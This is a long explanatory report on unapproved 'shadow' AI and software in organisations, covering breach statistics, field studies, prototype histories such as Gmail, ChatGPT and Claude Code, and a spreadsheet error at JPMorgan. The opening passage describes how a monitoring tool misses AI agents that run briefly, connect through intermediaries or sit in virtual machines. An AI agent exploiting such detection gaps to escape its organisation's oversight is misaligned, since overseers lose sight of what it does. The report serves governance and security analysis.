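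Some agents are harder to detect. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector identifies them from Windows' temporary record of the domain names it has looked up. In the tests, these entries expired within five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. The program also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that reached its AI service through an unknown intermediary, and one inside a virtual machine. Agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud leave no trace on the laptop.

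Agent Detector is designed to ignore connections from web browsers, so it would not count an employee who pastes a document into a chatbot's website, which is probably much of what the surveys measure. It can also overstate use, because two AI applications on the test laptop kept background services running even when nobody was using them. The paper does not estimate how common unapproved agents are, but proposes a trial across a real organisation to find out.

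### IBM's breach figures

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) does not quite support either of two claims that people often attribute to IBM: that shadow AI causes one data breach in five, and that it adds $670,000 to the cost of a breach.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people for the report at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. In the interviews, 20% said their organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, and 11% were unsure. The study included no organisations without a breach, so it can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

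The $670,000 is the difference between the average cost of a breach at organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million). IBM grouped the organisations by how much shadow AI they had, whatever caused the breach, so the difference is not the extra cost of a breach "caused by shadow AI", as the Journal of Accountancy describes it. For breaches that involved shadow AI, IBM gives an added cost of $200,000.

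Even the smaller figure may not be an effect of shadow AI. Suppose a breach costs $6 million at a large company and $3 million at a small one, regardless of which AI tools the staff use. If large companies made up 58% of the group with a lot of shadow AI and 36% of the other group, the average costs would be $4.74 million and $4.08 million. Those averages would almost exactly match IBM's, even though shadow AI had no effect on the cost of a breach.

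Company size is only one possible explanation. An organisation with too few security staff might fail to control AI tools and also respond slowly to a breach. IBM found that organisations with a severe shortage of security skills paid $1.57 million more than the rest, but it analysed each factor separately. Investigators may also examine an expensive breach more thoroughly and so find more unapproved tools. IBM warns that its sample is not statistical and that factors it left out could explain some results.

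For the next edition, IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* says that 43% had shadow AI incidents, up from 20%, and that those breaches cost an average of $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that IBM studies a different sample each year, so the rise does not follow the same organisations over time. Greater use of shadow AI is a plausible explanation, but respondents may also have become more familiar with the term. More frequent checks seem a less likely cause, since Emerging Europe reports that the share of organisations regularly auditing for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%.

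### Use and dependence

None of these figures measures how often work comes to depend on an unapproved tool. Two companies could each have 1,000 employees, 300 of whom use unapproved AI. At the first, the 300 might use a chatbot to polish their own emails, and would lose a few minutes a day without it. At the second, they might all process orders through one program that a colleague built, which would make that program a de facto production system. Both companies would report that 30% of staff use unapproved AI.

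A few survey questions come closer to measuring dependence. BlackFog found that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. Only 49% used unapproved tools, so some people must have made unapproved connections with approved tools. These connections can let other programs rely on an AI's output, but the survey doesn't show how many programs do, or whether work would stop if a connection broke.

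In the Melbourne survey, 66% of AI users said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, though some did so only rarely. Between 16% and 22% of employees reported each of the six sensitive uses of AI that 1Password asked about, which included making an important decision with the help of company data. Neither result separates approved tools from unapproved ones.

Most of these counts would miss the insurance company's claims assistant. The handlers use a chatbot that their employer has approved, so they could truthfully tell a survey that they use no unapproved tools. If they open it in a browser, Agent Detector would ignore it too. To find the assistant, a researcher would have to start with how claims are sorted, then ask which tools are involved, whether anyone approved them for that purpose, and who could do the work if those tools stopped working.

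## Field studies of unapproved tools

Long before ChatGPT, researchers went into companies to study why employees used software that IT had not approved. Such studies can follow one tool from its first user to the point where a department depends on it, which surveys rarely do, but they can't show how many workers use unapproved tools.

### Shadow IT before generative AI

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on shadow IT and business-managed IT. They searched six databases for work published between January 2000 and August 2018, combining words such as "shadow", "feral" and "rogue" with "IT", "systems" and "projects". The search produced 50 relevant papers, and they found the other 57 by following up references and authors. Forty-five of the papers were case or interview studies, and only five used experiments. The literature therefore contains much more evidence about how people explain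 shadow IT than about what reduces it.

The review sorts causes into three groups. Enablers let staff get or build their own tools, motivators give them a reason to do so, and missing barriers mean that nothing stops them.

| Group | Cause | Share of papers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablers | Technology is easier to obtain and use | 21% |
| | Staff know more about IT | 17% |
| Motivators | Official systems fall short | 41% |
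| | The IT function and the business unit don't understand each other | 41% |
| | Staff want to perform better, or copy their colleagues | 30% |
| | The IT function is slow | 21% |
| | Staff expect their own tool to cost less | 19% |
| | The business faces uncertain conditions | 10% |
| | The IT function lacks skills or people | 7% |
| | The business unit has lost power | 4% |
| Missing barriers | Restrictions are weak or absent | 12% |
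| | Staff don't know the rules or the consequences | 8% |

These percentages measure how often researchers wrote about a cause, which may differ from how common the cause is. Ignorance of the rules ranks near the bottom, for instance, but one study in the review found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so.

The most popular explanation, that official systems are inadequate, also has weaker support than the table suggests. If it were the main cause, people who used shadow systems should have rated the official system lower than non-users did. A study by Haag and colleagues, which the review cites, found that both groups thought the official system equally useful. Some people may want a second tool that does a particular job better, in which case improving the official system would not stop them.

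Two of the review's findings help explain why organisations lose control of pilots. Some organisations demanded extensive documentation even for small pilots, which gave business units a reason to keep the IT function out. And an employee who has not finished a project on time may quietly carry on with it to hide the failure, so a pilot can continue past its official end even if nobody depends on it yet.

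The benefits researchers mentioned most often were higher productivity (33% of papers) and innovation (25%), though companies had achieved the savings they expected in only a few cases. The most common risks were security and privacy (33%), poor connections to official systems (28%) and duplicated effort (26%). Researchers also discussed continuity in 15% of papers. One or two employees often build a shadow system and document it badly, so it may fail when they leave. The insurance company's claims assistant showed this weakness when it stopped working after one analyst's account expired.

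The risks seem more serious to some managers than to others. In one study that Klotz and colleagues describe, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did.

Motives may also have changed since 2018. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post-Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a later review, describes unapproved tools being used first for convenience, then out of necessity as organisations tried to keep operating through the pandemic, and later in a deliberate effort to improve how work gets done.

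### How a hidden tool becomes an official one

Shadow IT becomes business-managed IT when the IT function learns about it and agrees to let the business unit run it. This can take years. Kopper and Fuerstenau (2018) describe several intermediate stages. Senior managers may know nothing about a tool, or have heard that some group runs its own system, or take the tool for granted although nobody has registered it.

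One of their cases is an order management system at a German engineering company with more than 10,000 staff. A group of employees in the engineering and construction department began building it in the early 2000s because the IT department offered nothing suitable. Sales representatives and engineers used it to produce construction drawings, schedule orders and do calculations. The group ran it first on its own server and later on servers rented from outside suppliers, and copied its data into the company's main system by hand. Over the years it grew to several hundred users.

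As more managers learned about the system, they realised how much depended on it. The IT function took over the main servers and built automatic connections to the company's other software, but one IT manager admitted that the department still didn't really know which processes used the system, or how heavily. Managers eventually decided to make the IT function responsible for the database, the servers and access control. The engineers kept the drawings and calculations, because an IT manager saw no chance of building up that knowledge in the department.

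The company already depended on the system when it became official. By then, a review could have changed how the company ran the system, but could hardly have ended its use. Another IT manager said sales and engineering would be much more complicated without it.

In a second case, at an earlier stage, marketing staff at an electronics company bought an online service for organising events after shortages in the IT function had delayed them. About ten people used it, and they moved customers' details into the company's main records by spreadsheet. Some IT managers knew about the service, but the head of marketing and the compliance department did not. A member of the IT function saw no need to spend resources on the service until marketing was sure it would keep using it.

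For a prototype with ten users, that is a sensible attitude. But people may not be sure that a tool will stay in use until they already depend on it, as happened at the engineering company. It would have taken very little effort to set a date or a number of users at which the IT function would look again. Kopper and Fuerstenau chose their cases because they were extreme, so we can't tell from them how often a small hidden tool grows into a large one.

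A business unit can also run its own technology openly from the start. At a German retailer in the same study, the board gave the e-commerce department tens of millions of euros to build a new web shop without the central IT function. The shop opened in 2013 and came to handle more than 90% of the company's orders. The IT function had no control over the system, but the board could have stopped it.

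A tool's official status can change. In *From Shadow IT to Business-managed IT and Back Again*, Klotz, Westner and Strahringer (2020) use four cases to show how responsibility for a tool changes during its life, and argue that organisations should account for these changes when governing it.

*Shadow IT* (Raković, Sakal and colleagues, 2020) reviews 77 papers, 40 of them case studies, and describes a method for deciding what to do with a tool once the IT function has found it. The method grades each tool by its importance and quality. Under this method, the IT function should rebuild an important tool of poor quality or merge it into an official system. If the tool is important and good, the business unit and the IT function should divide the work of running it. A tool of little importance only needs an entry in a register and occasional monitoring.

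Under this method, the claims assistant would have needed only a register entry when its makers first tried it. By the sixth month it is clearly important, but whether to rebuild it or share responsibility for it depends on its quality, which nobody at the company has measured.

Late decisions can also create a lot of work. In one study that Raković and colleagues cite, 28% of shadow systems depended entirely on the company's main system for their data and functions, so the company could easily absorb them. But more than a third shared no data or functions with the main system, and integrating those would have taken great effort.

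Their review also found that local managers usually approve shadow IT, though official IT policy gives them no authority to do so. According to one model in the review, people with technical skills build tools in secret when they have little power to change official systems, and openly when they have more, often with support from the executives closest to them. The IT function may therefore be the last to hear about a tool that everyone in the department using it regards as approved.

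Hospitals have the same problem with more sensitive data. In *Benefits and Risks of Shadow IT in Health Care*, Baillette and Barlette drew on 220 articles and concluded that unapproved tools help staff work efficiently but give attackers new ways in. They recommend making staff more aware of the risks and adopting "zero trust" security, which checks every request for access, even from inside the network. They also call for research on how emergencies affect staff behaviour. The problem has since extended to AI. In a survey for Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, 17% of the 518 health care workers admitted using an unauthorised tool.

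Metro North Health, a public health service in Queensland, Australia, encourages its staff to disclose the unapproved tools they use. It tells them that "Not all Shadow IT is bad" and that assessing a tool typically takes about five business days. The makers of the claims assistant would accept a wait of up to two weeks, so they would have had no reason to avoid a one-week review.

### Shadow AI in Australian infrastructure

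The IT function at the engineering company could eventually take over a server, but much shadow AI consists of typing a question or uploading a document, which leaves far less to find. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, carried out the fullest field study of this newer problem. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 32 people at 27 organisations: ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications.

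The researchers found participants through professional networks and interviewed them by video for 45 to 60 minutes. Eighteen of the 32 were executives or senior managers, and most of the others led or specialised in technology or governance. The researchers left out how many participants made each point, partly to protect the organisations, so readers can't calculate percentages from the findings. All the organisations operate under Australia's rules for critical infrastructure, and staff in less regulated industries may behave differently. Senior managers may also be unaware of some unapproved use in their organisations.

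Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. Senior and technically skilled staff used it too. One participant had used it to prepare a technical report, and others mentioned administrators who could install anything and sometimes did so without approval. Developers also installed tools or ran models before asking permission, though participants described this as occasional experimentation that production work did not rely on.

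In several organisations, staff began using AI tools before there was any policy on them. One participant said staff were already using ChatGPT by the time there were rules, and "the inertia of that has continued". Approved tools often came late because of how these companies budget. Some plan five years ahead, and one participant described regulatory cycles of four years, so a company that had not foreseen the need for an AI tool could struggle to pay for one. Because this delay comes from budgeting, adding reviewers would not shorten it.

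Some managers knowingly tolerated unapproved tools until an official one was available. One expected to block them once staff had the official version, and another planned to cancel people's own subscriptions when Microsoft Copilot arrived. But by then staff were in the habit of using public tools, and they kept using them alongside the approved ones, especially where they found the official product less capable or harder to get.

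Other AI arrived through suppliers. Participants complained that suppliers switched features on, mentioned AI only in small print, and changed the underlying model whenever they liked. Curious employees would try a new feature for a couple of days before anyone had assessed it. One participant worried that an AI feature could reveal a colleague's salary by combining information the user already had permission to see. A conventional security check would not detect this, because the user would not have opened any forbidden file.

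The most advanced unapproved tools that participants reported were the document-search systems that became known when their builders wanted to share them. No control had detected them, so managers would not know about systems that only one person or a small team used.

Participants reported no shadow agents. Several firmly rejected the idea, and one said, "It's just chat." This may have been true of most staff, but the same managers had been slow to notice the search systems, and an agent on one developer's laptop would be at least as easy to miss. Settling the question would require inspecting computers at the infrastructure companies.

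Most of the incidents participants described involved information leaving the organisation. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys to public chatbots. In one case, programming material contained personal information, which made it a privacy breach. Another organisation's data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information being sent outside, produced more than 1,300 alerts in a month, or about 60 per working day. An alert is not necessarily a leak, and one employee can trigger many, so the figure is a better indication of the work involved in following up alerts than of how much information escaped.

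Participants generally considered these incidents minor. Some judged them by whether they involved customers' data. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think this test is too narrow for a company that runs a power or water network, because details of how the network operates can matter to national security. They also warn that organisations were citing the lack of visible harm as a reason to tolerate more unapproved use. Normalisation of deviance would begin this way, but one would also expect a period without serious harm if the risk were small.

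### Six kinds of control

Most of the organisations combined several controls:

| Control | What organisations did | What participants said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A few blocked all unapproved AI tools; others blocked particular ones, or waited until they could offer an approved tool | Staff can use their own devices or photograph the screen, and strict bans may damage trust |
| Monitoring | Tracked visits to AI services and uploads of data, then spoke to the staff involved | It reveals what staff want and allows a conversation, but one participant said it detects leaks only "to some extent" |
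| Nudges | Showed warnings about sensitive data, steered users towards approved tools, or turned off risky features | Managers can change behaviour without a ban, for example by pointing out that Copilot offers a choice of models |
| Exceptions | Let people go ahead after somebody formally accepted the risk, or gave units freedom within set limits | Units can experiment, but someone has to take responsibility |
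| Substitutes | Provided an approved tool, most often Copilot, and sometimes a safe place to experiment | Staff who don't get tools will find their own; a common tool reduces shadow AI but doesn't end it |
| Training | Taught staff about generative AI, sensitive data and their own accountability, often in compulsory courses | Many thought it more effective than technical restrictions, but courses rarely mentioned shadow AI |

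Monitoring was more common than outright blocking. One participant described the preference as "not to block, it's to monitor, to understand, to educate, and respond". This approach depends on someone having time to respond, which is doubtful at 60 alerts a day. Managers also often learned from monitoring that staff used a chatbot, but not what they used it for.

Substitutes were a dominant part of the strategy, and participants had good reasons for favouring them, because an approved tool can keep data under a contract and give staff a legitimate way to do the same work. But in older research, Haag and colleagues found that people can consider an official system useful and still adopt another. If so, providing Copilot will reduce the need for public chatbots but won't remove their attraction. Unapproved uses can also develop within an approved tool, as they did with the claims assistant.

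Of the six, exceptions come closest to an approval gate, because a named person has to accept the risk before use continues and can answer for the tool later. But they only work for people who ask, and many employees did not know which tools they were allowed to use or what counted as sensitive information. Training could address this if the courses covered both points.

### The case for and against blocking

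Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, which it attributed to having blocked every unapproved AI tool soon after ChatGPT became popular. The timing may have mattered, because its staff had little time to form habits, while staff elsewhere had formed them before any restriction arrived. If so, a company that imposes the same block today is unlikely to get the same result.

The block may also have merely hidden the problem. Employees who switched to their own phones would look the same in the company's monitoring as employees who had stopped. The study covered a single organisation and didn't check personal devices, so its results don't show which happened.

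Most other participants doubted that blocking could work, and several warned that it would drive people to personal devices, where, one pointed out, managers "can't see it at all". That also weakens the argument, because managers who cannot see personal devices cannot have watched use on them increase. The participants may be right, but they were making a prediction, and many of them worked for organisations that had already decided against a ban.

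Even if the critics are right that a block will push use onto personal devices, it may still reduce harm. Suppose 100 employees each paste ten work documents a month into a public chatbot on their office computers. After a block, 60 give up and 40 move to their phones, where copying a document is awkward, so each shares only two a month. Use on personal devices rises from zero to 80 documents a month, but the total falls from 1,000 to 80.

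The block does less about dependence, because those 40 people may still rely on the chatbot for important work and their employer has lost its best chance of finding out. The block would also have no effect on AI features inside approved software. A company that mainly fears leaks has a stronger case for blocking than one that mainly wants to know which tools its work depends on.

All of the organisations had blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on government advice, so they were not opposed to blocking in principle. That block was easy to accept because staff could use ChatGPT or Copilot instead. For the same reason, supplying an approved tool before restricting public ones, as some of the organisations did, seems the better order. A block should push fewer people onto their phones if they have something else to use at work.

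A company could test this by introducing a block in some offices a few months before others. It would need to compare uploads from office computers and ask staff anonymously what they do on their own devices. The block would have worked if upload alerts fell in the first offices and reported phone use barely rose. If reported phone use rose by nearly as much as office use fell, the block would mostly have moved use onto phones, as the sceptics expected.

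## Histories of prototypes that became products

When the German engineering company made its hidden order system official, it kept what its employees had built instead of starting again. Software companies often do the same with their prototypes, although a prototype usually lacks much of what a product needs.

### What a prototype leaves out

A program that works when its maker runs it may have no tests, no way to handle bad input, no limits on who can use it and no warning when it fails. Often nobody has agreed to maintain it. *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), an opinion article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, gives a checklist for AI tools entering production that includes monitoring, approved access to data, a named owner and a rehearsed way to undo the release.

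Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system, gave a rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) for the cost of turning a working program into a finished product. Making the program something that anybody can run, repair and extend triples its cost, because somebody has to generalise, test and document it. Making it work as part of a larger system triples the cost again, so the finished product costs nine times as much as the original program.

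Suppose the insurance company's claims assistant took five working days to build. By Brooks's rule, a version fit for the whole department would take nine times as long, or 45 days. The handlers would see no benefit from the extra 40 days, since the assistant would sort claims as before. AI may have raised this ratio. If it cut the first five days to one and left the other 40 unchanged, the product would take 41 times as long as the prototype. But AI can also write tests and documentation, so the ratio could rise or fall.

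Prototypes also tend to come with few written explanations. Brooks reports a colleague's observation that designers avoid documenting decisions they know are tentative, because they would then have to defend them.

Brooks advised software teams to build a first version and discard it: "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." Chemical engineers test a process in a small pilot plant before they build a factory, but software teams were promising customers the first thing they built. That first system was usually too slow, too big or too awkward, so the team had to redesign it. Delivering it to customers gave the team more time, but it made users miserable and gave the product a bad reputation.

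In *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, Brooks called this advice "too simplistic". He still expected first attempts to have flaws, but he thought users should be able to find them before the team had built a whole system. He recommended starting with a skeleton that runs but does nothing, then adding one function at a time. Users can then try the system early, and the team always has a working version.

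Growing a system this way makes it harder to decide where to require approval. Under the 1975 plan, the prototype and the product were separate programs, and anyone could check which one customers had, but a system that grows has no such separation. The OS/360 team's solution, controlling copies, would still work. Programmers could do whatever they liked with their own code in a "playpen" area. Once they handed a copy to the manager who combined the parts, they needed that manager's permission to change it. A version released for wider use could be changed only to fix crippling bugs.

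### Experiments inside machine-learning systems

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning made prototypes easier to build but harder to maintain. *Technical debt* is the future maintenance work that a quick solution creates.

At that time, teams often took a general-purpose learning package and wrote "glue code" to move data in and out of it. In a mature system, the learning code might make up 5% of the total and the glue code 95%. A demonstration shows that the learning code works, but the team then has to maintain the glue code too. The glue code also ties the team to one package, because trying another would mean rewriting much of it.

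The easiest way to try a new method was to add it to the live program as an optional branch. Each experiment took little work because the team could reuse the rest of the program, but abandoned branches accumulated. Ten branches that can each be on or off give 1,024 possible combinations, far more than most teams would test. Sculley and colleagues recommended reviewing the branches periodically and removing the unused ones.

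"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) warns about keeping a permanent environment for prototypes. It's useful for testing ideas, but if a team relies on it regularly, the main system may be too brittle to change. The paper describes "a significant danger" that a team short of time will put the prototyping system itself into service, even though results at small scale rarely match those at full scale. The paper draws on its authors' experience at Google and doesn't count how often this happened.

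### Knight Capital's retired code

Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, as a famous example of the danger. They write that the loss was "apparently" due to "obsolete experimental codepaths". The code was obsolete, but the US regulator's account gives no reason to think it was experimental.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. It had stopped using one of the system's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

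In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, four weeks after regulators approved it. Knight's new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On the first morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares collected in an account whose $2 million limit was not connected to any system that could halt trading.

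Knight is therefore a poor example of a prototype in real use. A review before Power Peg first went live would not have caught the fault, because Knight introduced it two years after it retired the function. Deleting the old code would have prevented the loss, and an automatic stop would have limited it. Sculley and colleagues' recommendation still makes sense, because an abandoned experiment left in a live program could fail in the same way.

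### Prototypes written by AI

Accounts from 2026 disagree about what usually happens to AI prototypes. Bandara and colleagues worry about experiments that slip into products, while INFORMS describes the opposite: executives applaud a demonstration and then "nothing changes on Monday". Neither offers a count, and both could be right, since a company that built a thousand prototypes and dropped 950 would still have 50 in use.

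The evidence is better on security flaws in AI-written programs. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave coding agents 200 tasks from open-source projects. One of the stronger agents produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 10.5%. About five out of six working solutions therefore had a security flaw that a demonstration would not reveal. The researchers chose tasks in which human programmers had introduced a flaw, so the rate of flaws in ordinary work should be lower, and newer models may do better.

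Some of these programs reach the public. In spring 2025 an employee of Replit, which sells AI coding tools, scanned 1,645 web applications made with a rival product, Lovable. In 170 of them, outsiders could read data such as users' names and email addresses because nobody had set proper database access rules. A prototype can appear to work perfectly without such rules. Replit had an interest in the result, and the scan did not show how many of the applications anyone relied on.

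### Gmail's five years in beta

Gmail grew much as Brooks later recommended. According to *How Gmail Happened* (McCracken, 2014), the Google engineer Paul Buchheit built the first version in a day by pointing an existing Google search tool at his own email. Colleagues asked him to make it search theirs too.

| Date | Stage | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | A search tool on a server at Buchheit's desk | One person, then other engineers |
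| Early 2004 | Internal email program | Almost all Google staff |
| 1 April 2004 | Public beta, by invitation | 1,000 outsiders, who could each invite a couple of friends |
| February 2007 | Open sign-up, and a paid edition for businesses | No official count |
| July 2008 | Still in beta | 25.3 million US visitors a month |
| July 2009 | Google removes the label | 36.9 million US visitors a month |
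| 2012 | Ordinary product | 425 million active users |

The American figures are estimates by the research firm comScore, reported in InformationWeek's *Google Gmail Passes AOL, Becoming Third Most Popular E-mail*. Google would say only that Gmail had "tens of millions" of users (Boulton, 2009, *Google Gmail Builds Momentum*).

Gmail's team had agreed that it must reach a certain standard before its public launch, and by then Google's staff had been testing it on their own mail. The "beta" label was accurate at launch, because Google ran the service on 300 old computers that no other team wanted and could not have given millions of people reliable email. Paul Buchheit, Gmail's creator, said the team couldn't launch without more machines, but couldn't get them because people doubted that Gmail could launch.

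Gmail scanned messages to choose advertisements. Google had also considered privacy and concluded that any violation would be a matter of perception. Within a week, 31 organisations disagreed and asked Google to suspend the service, and Google then explained its policies in more detail on the Gmail site. Limiting the number of users did not settle the dispute, because the objection was to what Gmail did with each message.

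By 2008 the beta label no longer described Gmail. Google (2008) was already promising paying customers 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. According to The Register's *Google strips beta wrapper from Gmail, Docs et al* (2009), Google claimed that more than 1.75 million businesses used the set of applications that included Gmail. A Google spokesperson told Torrens that the city of Washington, D.C. alone had 38,000 users (*Google Apps Gets Serious, Drops Beta Tag*, 2009).

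The same spokesperson said that Google had "a unique definition of the term beta", which amounted to meeting very high internal standards, and that a review the previous week had found that all the applications met them. But The Next Web quotes one of Google's product directors as admitting that the company had not had "a consistent set of policies or definitions around beta". *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (Vanacore, 2009) reported that Google also conceded it was removing the label mainly to attract business customers, not to mark a milestone in development.

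Gmail's "beta" label had put off cautious companies, though it was not a reliable guide to the risk. By the end, even Google treated it as a joke. *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* (Coleman, 2009) announced a setting that would restore the word "beta" for users who missed it.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. It passed a million users in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

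Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had used human ratings to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and it used an automatic filter to block some unsafe content. In its announcement, OpenAI warned that the chatbot could give wrong answers that sounded plausible. But it published no system card (a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) at launch. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said that the board had learned of the release from Twitter.

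Privacy concerns about ChatGPT became urgent after people had begun to depend on it. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority then imposed the temporary ban whose effect on programmers Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and did not check users' ages. Service resumed on 28 April, five months after the launch, once OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data, and a step asking users to confirm their age.

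ChatGPT's "Free Research Preview" label gave users fair warning about mistakes but did not exempt OpenAI from privacy law. The label was still at the bottom of the free version's page months after OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. Companies that wanted stronger data protection and control over employees' accounts had to wait until August 2023 for a business edition.

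### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as a prototype that engineer Boris Cherny built in September 2024. Anthropic gave it to its own staff that November, and the team says about half of the company's engineers were using it within five days. Anthropic released it as a public research preview on 24 February 2025 and made it generally available on 22 May. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion within about six months of general release.

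During the preview, the agent asked permission by default before it edited files or ran commands that could change a user's computer. Anthropic also published a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the agent, on the day the preview began. But a review of a model can't cover every fault in the software around it. In March 2025, an automatic update with a fault in its ordinary installation code changed file permissions and left some users' computers unusable.

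In October 2025, five months after Claude Code's general release, Anthropic added a stronger safeguard, a "sandbox" that limits which files and websites the agent can reach. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced requests for permission by 84%. Early users could tell from the preview label that they should expect faults and changes, but Claude Code was a public preview for only three months, compared with more than five years for Gmail.

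### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, at first mainly for paying subscribers and developers. Within days it was free to all Gemini app users. Google had not published a *model card*, its name for a document much like a system card.

Critics pointed to Google's earlier promises. In 2023 it agreed with the White House to publish reports on all significant new public releases, including the results of safety evaluations. It made further transparency commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set of promises explicitly exempted experimental models.

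Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google hadn't published the card because the model was labeled experimental. Doshi said such releases were meant to make a model available in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before general release. Doshi added that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

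This defence is partly reasonable, because a model may change during a trial and a document about an early version can soon be out of date. But people needed the information while they were using that version, and a free release to the public is hard to describe as limited. If Google had finished its safety tests, it could have published a dated summary and revised it later.

Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release and two months before general availability, which was earlier than its own rule required. Several policy specialists said it contained too little detail to show whether Google had kept its promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, an accusation Google denied.

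Google has since published at least one model card promptly for a model that was not yet generally available, releasing the card for Gemini 3 Pro on the same day as the model's "preview" in November 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also makes an "experimental" label less useful as an excuse for publishing late. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report no later than deployment, which it defines as making a model available to outsiders, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use that exception by calling a release experimental, but it would have to defend its claim about the release's main purpose.

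### The prototypes nobody writes about

The histories of Gmail, ChatGPT and Claude Code were written because the products succeeded. Buchheit had started an earlier web-based email program in about 1996 and abandoned it after a couple of weeks, and McCracken mentions it only because Gmail later became famous.

Histories of successful prototypes can make releasing early and checking later look like the better strategy even when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 teams release a prototype without a full review and 1% of them succeed, while 100 teams finish the review first and 4% succeed. The first group would produce ten famous products and the second group four, although the teams that waited were four times as likely to succeed. The histories would also leave out any harm done by the 990 failures.

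A fair comparison needs a list of prototypes drawn up before anyone knows which will succeed. A company could record each prototype when a second person starts using it, then check a year later which had gone through a review, which were still in use and which had caused harm.

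## Cases from companies and public bodies

Without such a list, outsiders learn about individual tools mostly from leaked records, employees who talk to reporters, and investigations after a loss. Five unusually well-documented cases come from a bank, American police forces, a US government department, the English health service, and Amazon.

### JPMorgan's risk model

The oldest case involves no AI. In 2012 the chief investment office of the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can pay their debts. In its own report, the bank blamed part of the loss on a spreadsheet error, according to Treasury & Risk (2013).

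The spreadsheet calculated *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in twenty. Banks limit the VaR of each trading desk. The chief investment office was over its limit when it asked the bank to approve a new model, which gave a lower VaR.

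According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the US Senate's investigation, the analyst who wrote the office's VaR model worked for the traders instead of the risk managers and had never built one before. He was "rushed" and "under a lot of pressure". He also ran the finished model, which had untested parts and needed someone to load important trading data by hand every day.

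JPMorgan reviewed new models before approving them, and its reviewers noticed this one's main weakness. ISG Research (2013) quotes the bank's finding that its Model Review Group had called the spreadsheet process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculations. Staff kept copying and pasting data into the spreadsheets "without sufficient quality control".

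The formula error was in the calculation of volatility, which measures how much prices or rates move from day to day. Forensic Legibility, an online collection of case studies, describes the mistake as dividing by a sum instead of an average. If a rate moves from *a* to *b*, the model should have expressed the change as a share of the average of the two:

(b − a) ÷ ((a + b) / 2)

The spreadsheet calculated this instead:

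(b − a) ÷ (a + b)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every result was half what it should have been. For example, if a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, which gives 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. Volatility is the standard deviation of these changes, so halving every change halves the volatility too.

In the simplest VaR model, daily changes follow a normal distribution, and the 95% VaR is 1.645 times the daily volatility times the value of the portfolio. For a $10 billion portfolio with a daily volatility of 1%, the VaR is about $165 million. The faulty formula would give about $82 million, so a desk with a $100 million limit would appear to be within it when it was really about 65% over. JPMorgan's model was more complicated than this, so the error may not have halved the final figure.

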